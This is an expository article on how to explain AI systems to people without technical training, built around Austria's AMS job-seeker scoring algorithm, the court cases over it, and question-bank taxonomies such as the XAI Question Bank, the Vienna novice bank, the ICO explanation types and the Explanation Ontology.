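# Explaining AI systems by category and level of detail

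## Explaining an AI system to people without technical training

An explanation of an AI system is information given in answer to a question about the system or one of its decisions. Many established methods of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, serve engineers, who ask such questions when they look for faults in a model. People without technical training also ask, often because a system's output affects their job search, visa or criminal case. Anyone who writes explanations for them has to decide which subjects to cover, from the data behind the system to the reasons for using it, and how much to say at once.

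The problem is most pressing in the public sector, where people cannot simply choose another provider. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) treats AI systems in public institutions as matters of public interest, open to public deliberation, because discrimination and misclassification mostly harm the people a system decides about, and because the harm grows when those people cannot see how a decision was made or contest it.

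Austria had a dispute of this kind in September 2026, over a government bill to amend the law on administrative procedure. The Austrian Economic Chamber attributed criticism of the bill to fear of digitalisation and spoke of AI-supported official notices in simple, standardised mass procedures. The fundamental-rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) warned of fully automated decisions by authorities and wanted humans to keep final responsibility. Which description fits the bill is largely a question of fact, and residents who want to take a side need the answer far more than they need training in statistics.

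### Whose questions, and about what

Suppose an employment office uses an AI system to score job-seekers. A local explanation gives the reasons for one person's score, while a global explanation describes the system as a whole, such as which characteristics generally raise or lower scores. A man who learns that his age and last occupation lowered his score can check whether the office recorded them correctly, and object if it did not. He needs a global explanation to find out how often the system is wrong or whether older people fare badly as a group, but that explanation will not reveal a mistake in his file. A system has made no decisions before its introduction, so citizens who have to judge it at that stage can use only global explanations and invented examples.

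Three terms describe the people who ask for an explanation. An AI novice has little or no technical knowledge of machine learning but may use AI products every day. A decision subject is a person the system makes decisions about. A domain expert, such as a job counsellor in an employment office, is competent in the field where the organisation uses the system. The terms overlap, since a counsellor with twenty years' experience of the labour market is usually an AI novice, and so is the job-seeker he or she advises.

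But they need explanations for different purposes. The job-seeker wants to know why she landed in a particular group, what she loses by it and how she can object. The counsellor has to decide whether to trust the score in a particular case, so he will ask what the formula leaves out and whether he may override it. A taxpayer who will never use or be assessed by the system is more likely to ask what it is for and who is responsible for its mistakes. Earlier qualitative research found that novices value information about a deployment's purpose and the institution responsible for it. Schmude and colleagues conclude from this that explanations for novices need to justify design choices as well as describe how the system works.

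It helps to distinguish explanation taxonomies from classifications of explanation methods. An explanation taxonomy sorts explanations, or the questions they answer, into named categories. Its makers often start from question banks, which are catalogues of typical questions about AI systems. Computer scientists also classify explanation methods by how software produces the information, for instance whether a method reads a model's own parameters or only probes its inputs and outputs, and whether it works on any model or just one type. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, both estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction, but they calculate it differently. A classification of methods therefore has to separate them, while an explanation taxonomy groups their results because they answer the same question. If LIME and SHAP were the only sources, many other categories in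 the taxonomy would stay empty, because no computation on a model can show why an authority bought it. Schmude and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that methods like these require technical knowledge novices do not have.

### The Austrian scoring system

The Vienna researchers tested their explanations using an Austrian system that never went into regular service. In 2016, the Public Employment Service Austria (AMS, from its German name) began developing the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), a tool for estimating job-seekers' chances on the labour market. Press and researchers mostly call it the AMS algorithm. A private company built the model. AMS announced the roll-out in October 2018, started a test phase that November and planned to make the tool compulsory for its counsellors from 1 January 2021.

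The system was meant to ration support. AMS pays for training and other programmes, and it wanted to spend the money where it would do most to get people back into work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed the technical and policy documents behind the plan. In those documents, AMS argued from its own experience that expensive programmes did not significantly raise the hiring chances of people with very good or very poor prospects, so the programmes were not cost-effective for those groups.

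Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists ten inputs in its judgment on the system:

- age group, gender and group of countries (a coarse measure of citizenship)
- education, occupational group and previous career
- health impairments and care duties
- the regional labour market
- how long the person's current case at AMS has been open

The Austrian employment algorithm uses a scale with only three steps for education, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The algorithm does not use motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

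AMAS uses these inputs to calculate how likely a person is to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It does this with logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The weights come from the records of earlier job-seekers. AMAS is simple compared with a language model, but Schmude and colleagues call it an AI system because they use the term for any algorithmic system with a machine-learning component.

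AMAS produces two probabilities for each person, one short-term and one long-term, and sorts people into three groups.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | More than 66% probability of at least 3 months' employment within the next 7 months | Less, on the assumption that they will find work anyway |
| B, medium chances | Everyone in neither A nor C | Most of the spending on programmes |
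| C, low chances | Less than 25% probability of at least 6 months' employment within the next 2 years | Less from AMS, with supervision by an external institution |

The two thresholds apply to different forecasts, not to a single scale. A 20% chance on the short-term measure does not by itself put a woman in group C. If her long-term chance is 50%, she is in group B.

How much people in group C stood to lose is less clear than the plan suggests. According to PPC Land, they had access to 90 to 95% of support measures, with expensive specialised training as the exception. That training may be what matters most to somebody who hopes to retrain for a new occupation.

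The score was intended as a recommendation. Counsellors would discuss it with the job-seeker and could override it if they gave a reason. If the job-seeker assessed their own chances differently, the counsellor had to note the disagreement in the support agreement.

### What critics objected to

Gender drew the most public concern. In the developer's published example model, being female lowered a person's score, and care duties counted only against women. AMS defended both features as accurate. Its president said that care duties had a minimal observed effect on men's job prospects, and that a realistic forecast had to capture the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The Austrian Academy of Sciences also quotes Johannes Kopf of the AMS board as arguing that a system which takes this reality into account "logically" cannot itself discriminate.

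The first part of this defence has some merit. A forecast that ignored a real disadvantage would overestimate the chances of the people who face it, and under the AMS rules a woman whose lower score moves her from group A to group B gains support. But the same deduction can move another woman from B to C, and she loses support because employers have treated women like her badly in the past. Kopf's further claim does not follow from the forecast's accuracy, because someone had to decide what AMS would do with a low score.

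Allhutter and colleagues dispute the premise that the data simply mirror the labour market. Developers chose the data sources, attributes and method, and those choices present unemployment as a matter of personal characteristics. Of the ten inputs, only the regional labour market describes anything other than the job-seeker. Other critics complained that the system lacked transparency, that job-seekers had no proper remedy against a classification and that the model used sensitive information. The Academy's own study recommended rights of access and objection for job-seekers, public consultations and new training for counsellors. That study is not independent of Allhutter and colleagues' critique, because largely the same researchers carried it out, on behalf of the Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. In a legal analysis, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) find risks to data protection,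 transparency and procedural fairness.

### The ban and the court cases

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited AMS from processing data with AMAS from the start of 2021, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It found the statute governing AMS too general, arguing that a score adds new information about a person and that the law would have to provide for this expressly. It also found a breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, Article 22 forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. AMS pointed to its internal guidelines, which left the final decision to counsellors. The authority replied that such guidelines did not bind AMS, that nobody could review compliance with them, and that a counsellor might still rely on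 the score alone in individual cases.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies banks with scores. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice to grant or refuse credit depends decisively on that score.

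Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS and overturned the 2020 judgment. It agreed with AMS that the statute was clear enough to permit the processing as such, but disagreed with it on Article 22. Even if a counsellor formally had the final say, the score counted as the decision if in practice it determined a job-seeker's group, and the AMS statute had no provision allowing such a decision. The lower court had never established how counsellors were to use the score and what else they were to weigh, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for a new hearing.

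On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, this time based on findings about how the software was used. According to PPC Land's report of the judgment, a personal interview preceded every assessment, counsellors were authorised or even obliged to depart from the computed value, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored how often counsellors made changes. Counsellors were given the reasons for each classification, which is a local explanation, and could ask a designated colleague to check whether a result was plausible. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their own discretion, but the court saw no indication that AMS counsellors would do so. Since AMAS never became compulsory, nobody can know whether counsellors would have kept exercising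 their own judgment in routine use.

The ruling also affects what job-seekers could have demanded to know. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the intended consequences. If the counsellor makes the decision, as the court found, the job-seeker cannot rely on that right, though she needs an explanation just as much.

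Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal and left the authority only an extraordinary one. Eurofound, an EU agency, interprets the judgment as supporting continued use of the tool, but AMS no longer has a system to use. The ban also covered storing the data, so AMS deleted almost everything in autumn 2020. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf values the lost development at around 2.5 million euros. He ruled out a revival and said that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations used then. An extraordinary appeal could therefore change the legal verdict on AMAS but would not bring the system back.

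In these five years of litigation, the judges argued mainly about what counsellors would do with the regression formula's output and what the law allowed AMS to do. A citizen who had been told only about the formula could not have followed the case. Schmude and colleagues sort their explanations of the system into four categories: data (what the system learned from), system details (how it computes), usage (how people operate it) and context (who deploys it, why and for whom). Everyone first receives short base explanations and can then ask for more detailed on-request explanations.

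## How categories of explanation are built from people's questions

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, derived the four categories from interviews in which people without technical training questioned a researcher about an AI system. The procedure is common in qualitative research:

1. Collect questions, by interviewing people or by watching them use a system.
2. Code each question, which means giving it a category label from an existing list.
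3. Write a new category for questions that fit nowhere.
4. Have several people code the same material independently and compare their labels.
5. Merge categories that coders cannot tell apart, and drop those that matter for only one product.
6. Try the list on a different system. Whatever does not fit there goes back to step 3.

Coding people's questions into categories takes judgement. One job counsellor in the Vienna interviews asked about the sample size of the training data, which was easy to code because the counsellor had read the question from an older list. Another counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?" The older list had nothing on this, so the researchers added a category for the system's place in an organisation. A care worker asked whether you can shower with a health wristband. This could have gone under the older list's question about the scope of a system's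 capability, but the researchers put it under everyday operation and kept capability for questions about what the device does in general. Another team could reasonably have chosen capability.

### The practitioners' question bank

The older list comes from research on context-aware applications, which are programs that react to a user's situation. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey crowdsourced questions about scenarios with such programs and sorted them by what people wanted to know. Schmude and colleagues summarise the result as five types: what, why, why not, what if and how to. A job-seeker could ask all five about AMAS: "What group am I in?", "Why am I in it?", "Why am I not in group B?", "What if I finish an apprenticeship?" and "How do I get into group B?" The types don't depend on a particular technology, which is probably why later researchers could reuse them for machine learning.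 *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes a mobile app with built-in explanations for eight question types.

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started by listing the explanation methods that computer scientists had already developed, then worked out which user question each method could answer. They used Lim and Dey's question types where these fitted and added three categories for descriptive information, namely input, output and performance. The resulting XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank has nine categories.

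| Category | Example for AMAS | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whose records did the weights come from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does my percentage mean? | A description of the result |
| Performance | How often is the forecast wrong? | Error rates and known limitations |
| How | What generally raises or lowers a score? | Weights for the whole model, or simplified rules |
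| Why | Why am I in group C? | The contribution of each characteristic to this score |
| Why not | Why am I not in group B? | The characteristics that made the difference |
| What if | What if I moved to another region? | A display of how the score changes with one input |
| How to be that | What is the least that would have to change to put me in group B? | A very similar person with a different result |
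| How to still be this | How much could change without moving me out of group B? | A rule that covers the person's case |

A bank like this mostly contains questions that existing techniques address. To find out what it missed, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Each one first listed the questions that users of an AI product would ask, then went through the bank's categories. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers discarded 22 that made sense for only one product, such as a request for an article summary, and formed five new kinds of question from the remaining 24 under the heading "Others". These covered how the system changes over time, how to improve it, why it uses a certain feature, what a technical term means and how other people have fared with the system.

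The practitioners often ranked *why* and *why not* questions at the top and repeatedly put performance at the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI. These rankings are second-hand, since designers at a single company reported what they believed their users wanted to know. Liao and colleagues also do not claim that the question bank is complete.

### Testing the bank on users

In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) noted that hundreds of papers cited the question bank, but they found hardly any that had checked it against real users. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud for about 25 minutes each while using an AI image-search tool for their own research. Nobody prompted the art historians to ask for explanations. Three researchers then coded the transcripts in four rounds, using the bank's 49 questions as labels. After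 each round, they argued over every label until they agreed.

They ended up with 11 new questions. Some concerned the results, such as which museum a picture came from or why the tool showed certain images before the user had done anything. Others were about the effect of a setting, whether the tool learned from the user's own searches, and who was responsible for it. Two questions about buttons and functions went into a new category for the user interface. The coders also had trouble with the old questions, often matching the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They kept both and wrote definitions for every question in the bank.

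Sipos and colleagues say Liao's team left usability out because the existing guidelines did not tell designers how to act on it, and object that a need exists whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. They are right, but a bank that covers every button starts to become a user manual. Sivaprasad and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, where they applied the bank to feedback on a tool that predicts the success of fertility treatment. The bank concentrates on the model's reasoning and data, but the tool's users mainly questioned its design and features. One complained that the tool had no question about a particular medical condition.

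### What AI novices asked

Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 AI novices aged 25 to 89. Six job counsellors and six current or former job-seekers discussed AMAS. The other twelve discussed a health wristband for older people in care, which raises an alarm when the wearer falls and records sleep, movement and eating for the care organisation. This second group consisted of two care workers, a doctor, and nine people who were retired or were relatives.

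Each participant read a short description of the system and learned that they would vote on adopting it, as in a small referendum. They could ask anything they liked for 30 minutes, and for the last 15 they also had a shortened, 20-question version of the XAI Question Bank to give them ideas. The lead author answered aloud, using public information he had prepared. Participants then wrote yes or no on a ballot. Before asking questions and again after voting, they rated their understanding, their confidence in their decision, and the system's risks and benefits.

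The wristband won by eleven votes to one. AMAS lost by six to five, and one counsellor declined to vote.

| Category | Subject of the questions | Number | Where most of them came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Intention behind the deployment | 18 | AMAS |
| | Deployment process | 19 | AMAS (13) |
| | Consequences | 9 | Both |
| | Development | 9 | AMAS (8) |
| | Target group | 10 | Wristband (8) |
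| | Responsibility | 4 | No split given |
| | Whether the deployment is right | 9 | No split given |
| Usage | Operation as a tool | 31 | Wristband (30) |
| | Effects on relations between people | 14 | AMAS (13) |
| | Place in the organisation | 28 | Both |
| | Misuse | 2 | AMAS (2) |
| | Example cases | 6 | Both |
| | Costs | 8 | Wristband (6) |
| Data | Privacy and misuse of data | 11 | No split given |
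| | Other questions about data | 32 | No split given |
| System details | Input features | 31 | AMAS (28) |
| | Functionality | 34 | Wristband (30) |
| | Limitations | 23 | Both |
| | Errors | 21 | Both |
| | Reliability | 7 | Both |
| | Meaning of machine-learning concepts | 14 | Both |
| | Output, learning, logic, algorithm | 57 | No split given |

The paper gives totals of 69 questions for context, 89 for usage, 43 for data and 187 for system details, which it calls "system specifications". The seven context counts add up to 78, not 69, so at least one of the context figures is wrong.

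Nearly half of all questions concern system details, but the order in which questions came up suggests that novices don't mainly want technical information. Many questions about system details, and most of those about data, came up only after participants saw the practitioners' question bank, and participants read some of them aloud from it. Questions about reliability also came up only then. But people asked unprompted about errors, limitations and the features AMAS used. The IBM designers seem to have underestimated how much lay users care about a system's mistakes.

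The researchers called their list the XAI Novice Question Bank. Its standard questions on context and usage are all new compared with the practitioners' bank, as is a question on whether the data are correct, representative and safe. The researchers also reworded the old question about technical terms, because participants often knew neither the word nor the concept behind it. For example, one job-seeker objected, "That's just an input, isn't it?" after reading that a system was "trained" on data.

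However, the Novice Question Bank lacks the practitioners' favourite questions, *why* and *why not*. The researchers had no individual predictions to show, so they had removed these from the shortened bank, along with *what if* and related questions. Participants were also voting on the system as a whole. The closest match is a small group of questions about example cases, and several participants wanted to know how the algorithm would treat them personally. The Novice Question Bank is therefore a good list of global questions, but an office that has to explain individual scores also needs the older bank.

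### Confidence, understanding and perceived risk

Nine participants felt more confident in their decision after the explanations. Self-reported understanding rose for four people, fell for six and stayed the same for 13. One job-seeker explained the drop by saying, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Such a drop need not mean the explanations failed. Schmude and colleagues point to earlier research in which tested understanding rose while self-reported understanding fell, probably because people had noticed how much they did not know.

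The ratings are also hard to compare. Only four of the 24 participants had said at the start that they did not understand the system well, but people meant very different things by understanding. One counsellor could describe what AMAS was for and what remained unclear about it, while an 80-year-old retiree based a high rating on television programmes about AI. Nobody took a test with right and wrong answers, so the explanations may have made people more confident without teaching them much. There was also no comparison group, so the study cannot rule out that making the decisions raised their confidence by itself.

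Opinions of AMAS changed a great deal, and in different directions, although everyone drew on the same information. One counsellor learned that the "regional labour market" input also stood in for a person's place of residence, and called it "quite discriminatory". Another came to see more benefit for society because the state might save money. Views of the wristband barely changed, with participants seeing it as low in risk and high in benefit throughout.

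Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from comparing two different systems, a wristband and AMAS. A wristband has a battery and gets wet, so people will ask about charging and showers whatever they think of the risks. Participants were critical of the institution that AMAS belonged to, which the researchers consider a likely reason for their questions about intentions. The AMAS group's first ratings also covered every combination of risk and benefit, so not everyone in it saw high risk. A better test would compare the questions of people who disagree about the risks of the same system.

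### How far coders agree

All these counts depend on how the coders applied the labels. In Vienna, three coders independently checked an intermediate version, but the paper gives no figure for their agreement, and the papers on the practitioners' bank and its extension don't give one either. At IBM, one researcher did the coding and discussed it with colleagues, and the Berlin team debated until it reached consensus. These methods are good enough for a list meant to show the range of possible questions, but are a weaker basis for claims about which category is the largest.

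The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two coders will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 20 questions into two categories, context and usage. They agree on context for 9 questions and on usage for 7, and disagree about the other 4. Observed agreement is 16 out of 20, or 0.80. One coder chose context 12 times and the other 10 times. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, the probability that both chose context would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability that both chose usage would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

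The same 80% agreement can also be slightly worse than chance. If each coder labels 18 of the 20 questions as usage and 2 as context, but they never pick the same question for context, they still agree on 16. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

### Eliciting questions from use case tables

In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, a preprint from late 2026, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) tested whether people can raise questions about software by reading about it. A use case table describes step by step how a user and a program interact to reach a goal. Thirteen employees of Avacon Netz, all with a technical background, read twelve such tables and noted where they needed an explanation. Six tables covered Microsoft Teams, and six covered Envilio, a specialised program for designing electrical grids.

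Two coders sorted the notes into a scheme that other researchers had developed for everyday software. They found 153 explanation needs:

- 67 about system behaviour
- 52 about interaction, meaning how to operate the software
- 23 about specialist knowledge
- 10 about privacy and security
- 1 about the user interface

The coders agreed in 76% of cases, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.72, using Brennan and Prediger's version, which assumes that coders labeling at random would use each label equally often. With six labels, counting "no need", chance agreement is one sixth. This assumption raises kappa when a few categories dominate, and in the lopsided example above it would raise it from −0.11 to 0.60. Here it makes little difference. A rough estimate of Cohen's kappa from the final distribution of labels is 0.67, still in the range researchers conventionally call substantial.

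Burgath and colleagues' participants each came up with about twelve explanation needs in roughly 45 minutes. The team cites a study in which interviews produced as many in 34 minutes, but the interviews required an interviewer. In the online survey reported in *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025), people gave only about two each. Both teams gave participants a taxonomy to help them think of needs, so neither result shows what people would have asked unaided.

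The main advantage is that tables exist before there is a prototype, so an employment office could collect questions before paying anyone to build a scoring system. But it would have to put more into the tables than the steps on the screen. None of the scheme's five main categories covers why an organisation uses the software or who is accountable for it, which are the subjects the Vienna participants added.

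### Questions that nobody asks

People cannot ask about things they do not know exist. Several participants in Vienna said they were missing something important but could not name it. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps blind spots. Participants blamed a lack of mathematics, too little preparation or the pressure of the interview, and some said that problems would show up only in practice. Others wanted someone else to judge for them, and one asked the researcher whether he would have voted yes. Only two of the nearly 400 questions concerned misuse, but this is weak evidence of how much misuse matters, because people have to imagine an abuse before they can ask about it.

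Showing people a list of questions helps, and participants found the practitioners' bank very useful, but a list also steers people towards the subjects it covers. All the Vienna participants received the bank after 15 minutes, so nobody knows what they would have asked in another 15 minutes without it.

The choice of system shapes the result just as strongly. If the researchers had studied only AMAS, the category of operation as a tool would have been based on one question. If they had studied only the wristband, the category of input features would have been based on three. Burgath and colleagues saw the same thing with ordinary software. Envilio prompted 105 needs and Teams 48, although the Teams tables had more steps. Envilio was new to the company and made for specialists, whereas the staff already used Teams every day.

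Schmude and colleagues consider 24 interviews enough to capture most themes, citing research that puts the minimum at 16 to 24. That may be true for these two systems, but the interviews don't show what people would ask about a third. Anyone who adopts the bank for a different system should expect to add questions, and to do so early. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) gives a practical reason for starting early with robots. An explanation can use only information that the developers had the robot record, so they need to know the likely questions before they decide what to log.

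## What data, system details, usage and context each cover

For *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues wrote 36 short explanations of AMAS, nine in each of the four categories. They also invented a job-seeker, Harald G., so that readers could apply the explanations to a case. Harald is 49 and has worked as a waiter. A knee operation put him out of work for long stretches, and for a time he cared for his mother. He is now highly motivated and wants to retrain. AMAS puts him in group C, so he would get stabilising measures and closer supervision instead of courses. He can have his data corrected but cannot appeal against the decision. To find out why he is treated this way, and whether he should be, he needs information from all four categories.

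### Data

The data category covers what the system learned from. In the earlier question bank, Schmude and colleagues divided it into the type, source and attributes of the training data. The later explanations deal with format, content and limitations. Typical questions are "What is the source of the training data?" and "Are the data correct, representative and safe?"

AMAS was trained on the records of earlier job-seekers, which describe each person's working life in a few coarse values. Health impairment is recorded as present or absent, and age as under 30, 30 to 49, or 50 or over. Part of a person's work history is recorded as whether they had a job on at least 75% of days in the past four years, which Harald did not. The system registers care duties only for women, so his record shows the gap in his employment but not that he spent some of it looking after his mother.

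Without this information, a reader cannot judge whether what happened to earlier job-seekers is a good guide to their own prospects. AMAS may have learned from people whose gaps looked like Harald's but had different causes.

### System details

System details cover how the system computes. In the earlier study, Schmude and colleagues called this category "system specifications". It is the longest category in their question bank, with ten subcategories ranging from input features to the meaning of machine-learning terms. The later explanations group the material under features, model and examples. People ask which characteristics the system uses and why, what kind of output it gives, and what mistakes it is likely to make.

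For AMAS, the system details include the regression formula and its weights. Harald's apprenticeship raises his score, but not by enough to move him out of group C. A novice can learn more from examples than from the formula. In the study material, an invented woman named Schifteh, who has a degree and would work in IT, has a 30% chance of employment. Martin, who has only compulsory schooling and works as a cleaner, has a 52% chance. Living in the Vienna district of Favoriten lowers Schifteh's score.

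If Schifteh knew only her percentage, she could not tell whether her address had affected it, whether a further qualification would help, or how much to rely on the number.

### Usage

Usage covers how people operate the system and how it fits into their work. Its subcategories range from everyday operation to misuse and costs. Typical questions are "Who operates the system?" and "How can the system be misused?" The two participants who raised misuse in the earlier study were thinking of welfare fraud and of the police using the system.

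Counsellors would have operated AMAS and could have overridden its scores. When deciding whether to do so, they could have considered Harald's motivation, which the formula has no input for. One counsellor in the earlier study said that some people open up only after several conversations, and asked whether the algorithm would still leave room for them.

A reader who knows the formula but not the procedure cannot tell whether the score is advice or, in effect, the decision. The Austrian courts spent years on this question.

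### Context

Context explanations describe why an institution deploys a system, who is behind it, who is responsible for it and whom it is for. The bank's seven subcategories also include the consequences of a deployment and whether it is right.

AMS aimed to make consultations more efficient, support measures more effective and decisions less arbitrary. The researchers gave participants a mock newspaper article, modelled on an Austrian press report, that also mentioned targets tied to the three groups. The employment office was still developing these targets, but they could eventually influence how it distributed its money. They would matter to Harald because a counsellor who has to meet them may be less free to depart from a score than the rules suggest.

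Without context, a reader cannot tell whether a low score is meant to lead to more help or less. Another employment office could use the same formula and weights to find the people who most need expensive training.

### Describing a system and judging it

Descriptive information covers what a system does. Normative information helps people judge whether it should do this, and includes the reasons its owners give for it. Schifteh's 30% and Martin's 52% are descriptive. To decide whether a public office may acceptably treat the two differently on this basis, people need to know the office's goal, what the score leads to and who is responsible for the result. Analysing the formula can't supply these facts, so most normative information comes under context.

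Schmude and colleagues match system details to the question "What did the system do?" and context to "Why did the system do [this]?" The second question can be descriptive or normative. For example, when Harald asks "Why is Harald in group C?", the question is descriptive if he wants to know which of his characteristics and their weights put him there, and normative if he wants to know why AMS lets a formula sort people at all.

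The division is imperfect in other ways too. The name of the company that built AMAS is a plain fact, but it belongs to context. The bank's question about features belongs to system details even though it is about *why* the system uses them, and an honest answer has to justify the use of gender.

Schmude and colleagues list no information to provide for one question in the bank, "Is the system's deployment right?", because the answer depends on personal judgement. Participants had asked, for instance, whether it makes sense to penalise job-seekers and whether anyone can sort every human being by a few variables. An explanation can help them form their own opinion but should not supply one.

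Even the material is hard to present neutrally. Schmude and colleagues point out that institutions often choose a system in private and may not disclose their real purpose. Whoever writes the explanation also has to interpret the values involved. It therefore seems safest to attribute every reason and include opposing views. For example, an explanation that said AMS expected less arbitrary decisions, but omitted that its critics expected discrimination, would be closer to an advertisement.

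### Questions on the border

To classify a question that seems to fit two categories, it helps to ask what would have to change for its answer to change. If the answer would change with different records, the question belongs to data. If it would change with a different formula, the question belongs to system details. New instructions to counsellors point to usage, and a new law or policy goal points to context. Some questions still fit two categories, usually because they combine two questions.

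The bank puts bias in a training set under data, which is right if the records leave out part of the population. But the records could also be complete and correct and show that employers passed over women, in which case more records from the same labour market would show the same thing. What AMS should do with an accurate record of unfair treatment is a question about context. An explanation that the data are representative, with nothing more, would be true but would still mislead a woman who asked because she feared discrimination.

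A **counsellor's power to overrule a score** is a rule of procedure, so it belongs to usage. The likelihood that counsellors will use this power is harder to classify, but workload and management targets affect it, and both are part of the context. Readers need the rule and the pressures together, because the power doesn't protect anyone if counsellors have no time to use it.

The bank lists **error rates** under system details, but a single rate doesn't show how differently errors can affect people. A woman whom AMAS wrongly puts in group A gets too little support because AMS expects her to manage alone. If it wrongly puts her in group C, she may lose access to expensive specialised training. People also ask what they can do about a mistake. A care worker who discussed the health wristband wanted to know how quickly she could report a false alarm. The researchers coded her question under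 errors and limitations, although the answer would describe a procedure, which belongs under usage.

The two Vienna studies put the **right to appeal** in different categories. The earlier one counted a counsellor's question about options for correction as usage, while the later one lists the fact that people cannot contest decisions under context. Both choices make sense, because people can object to different things. Harald can have a wrong entry corrected, and his counsellor would have to note his disagreement in the support agreement. Both are office procedures, but whether he is entitled to have somebody else review the decision depends on the law. A job-seeker looking for a way to object cannot be expected to know this distinction, so it is better to give the information in both places.

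### The regulator's six types

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations differently in its guidance for organisations. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for a decision, in non-technical language
- **Responsibility:** who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
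- **Data:** what data the organisation used for the decision and for training
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- **Safety and performance:** how the organisation made the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust
- **Impact:** what the system and its decisions may do to the person and to society

Each of the ICO's explanation types has a process-based part, which shows how the organisation designed and governed the system, and an outcome-based part, which deals with one particular decision. A process-based data explanation of AMAS would describe how AMS checked the training records, and an outcome-based one would list the entries about Harald. In the Vienna bank, the data category covers training data, while the information fed into the system for each person counts as a feature and belongs to system details. Harald would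 probably look for his own record under data, so the ICO's arrangement is easier to follow here.

| Question about AMAS | Vienna category | ICO type |
|---|---|---|
| Are the training data biased? | Data | Data, fairness |
| May the counsellor overrule the score? | Usage | Responsibility |
| How often is the forecast wrong? | System details | Safety and performance, fairness |
| Who can review my case? | Usage or context | Responsibility |
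| What happens to people in group C? | Context | Impact |
| Why did AMS want the system? | Context | None of its own |

The ICO's scheme makes fairness hard to overlook by treating it as a separate type of explanation. It suggests showing whether a similar person of a different gender or ethnicity would have received the same decision. For AMAS, this comparison would show that a woman scores lower than a man with otherwise identical entries, and may therefore end up in a different group. To learn this from the Vienna explanations, a reader would have to combine the weight for gender, in system details, with the consequences, in context. However, a separate fairness type overlaps with other types. The ICO says that the fairness of the dataset also belongs to the data explanation, and error rates come up under both fairness and performance.

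The guidance gives less attention to the system's purpose. An organisation can justify its choice of system under safety and performance, or discuss the wider effects under impact, but no type of explanation is dedicated to why it wanted a system at all. The guidance also repeatedly asks organisations to show what steps they took. It asks for test results too, but an organisation could easily describe its precautions at length and say little about what happened to people. The scheme suits a person who has received a decision better than a citizen who has to vote on whether to introduce the system.

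### Types defined by purpose

The Explanation Ontology sorts explanations by the kind of answer a person wants. In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable description of concepts and how they relate. This one lets system designers look up which type of explanation answers a question and what information they need to produce it. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) takes nine types from the research literature. For example, a case-based explanation refers to earlier cases, a counterfactual one describes what would have happened with different inputs, and a trace-based one lists the steps that led to the result.

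Each type has conditions that the available information must meet. A contrastive explanation answers "Why this rather than that?" and requires both results, the facts that led to the first, and the facts that would have led to the second. Harald could use one to learn why he is in group C rather than B. In the Vienna scheme, the same answer would be part of system details. The ontology is thus better at showing designers how to build an answer, and it can reveal that a system does not store the information needed.

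The ontology is less helpful for deciding what the public should know. All nine original types explain a recommendation that a system has already made, so none covers the decision to introduce the system. The word "contextual" can also be misleading. In the ontology, a contextual explanation covers the user, the situation or the broader environment only to the extent that they affected the computation. In a clinic, it could include a patient's other conditions, but not the clinic's reasons for buying the system.

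The expanded *Explanation Ontology* by Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues has fifteen types of explanation. Six are new, and the team credits them to another paper. These six have the same names as the ICO's six types and nearly the same definitions, so neither scheme independently confirms the other.

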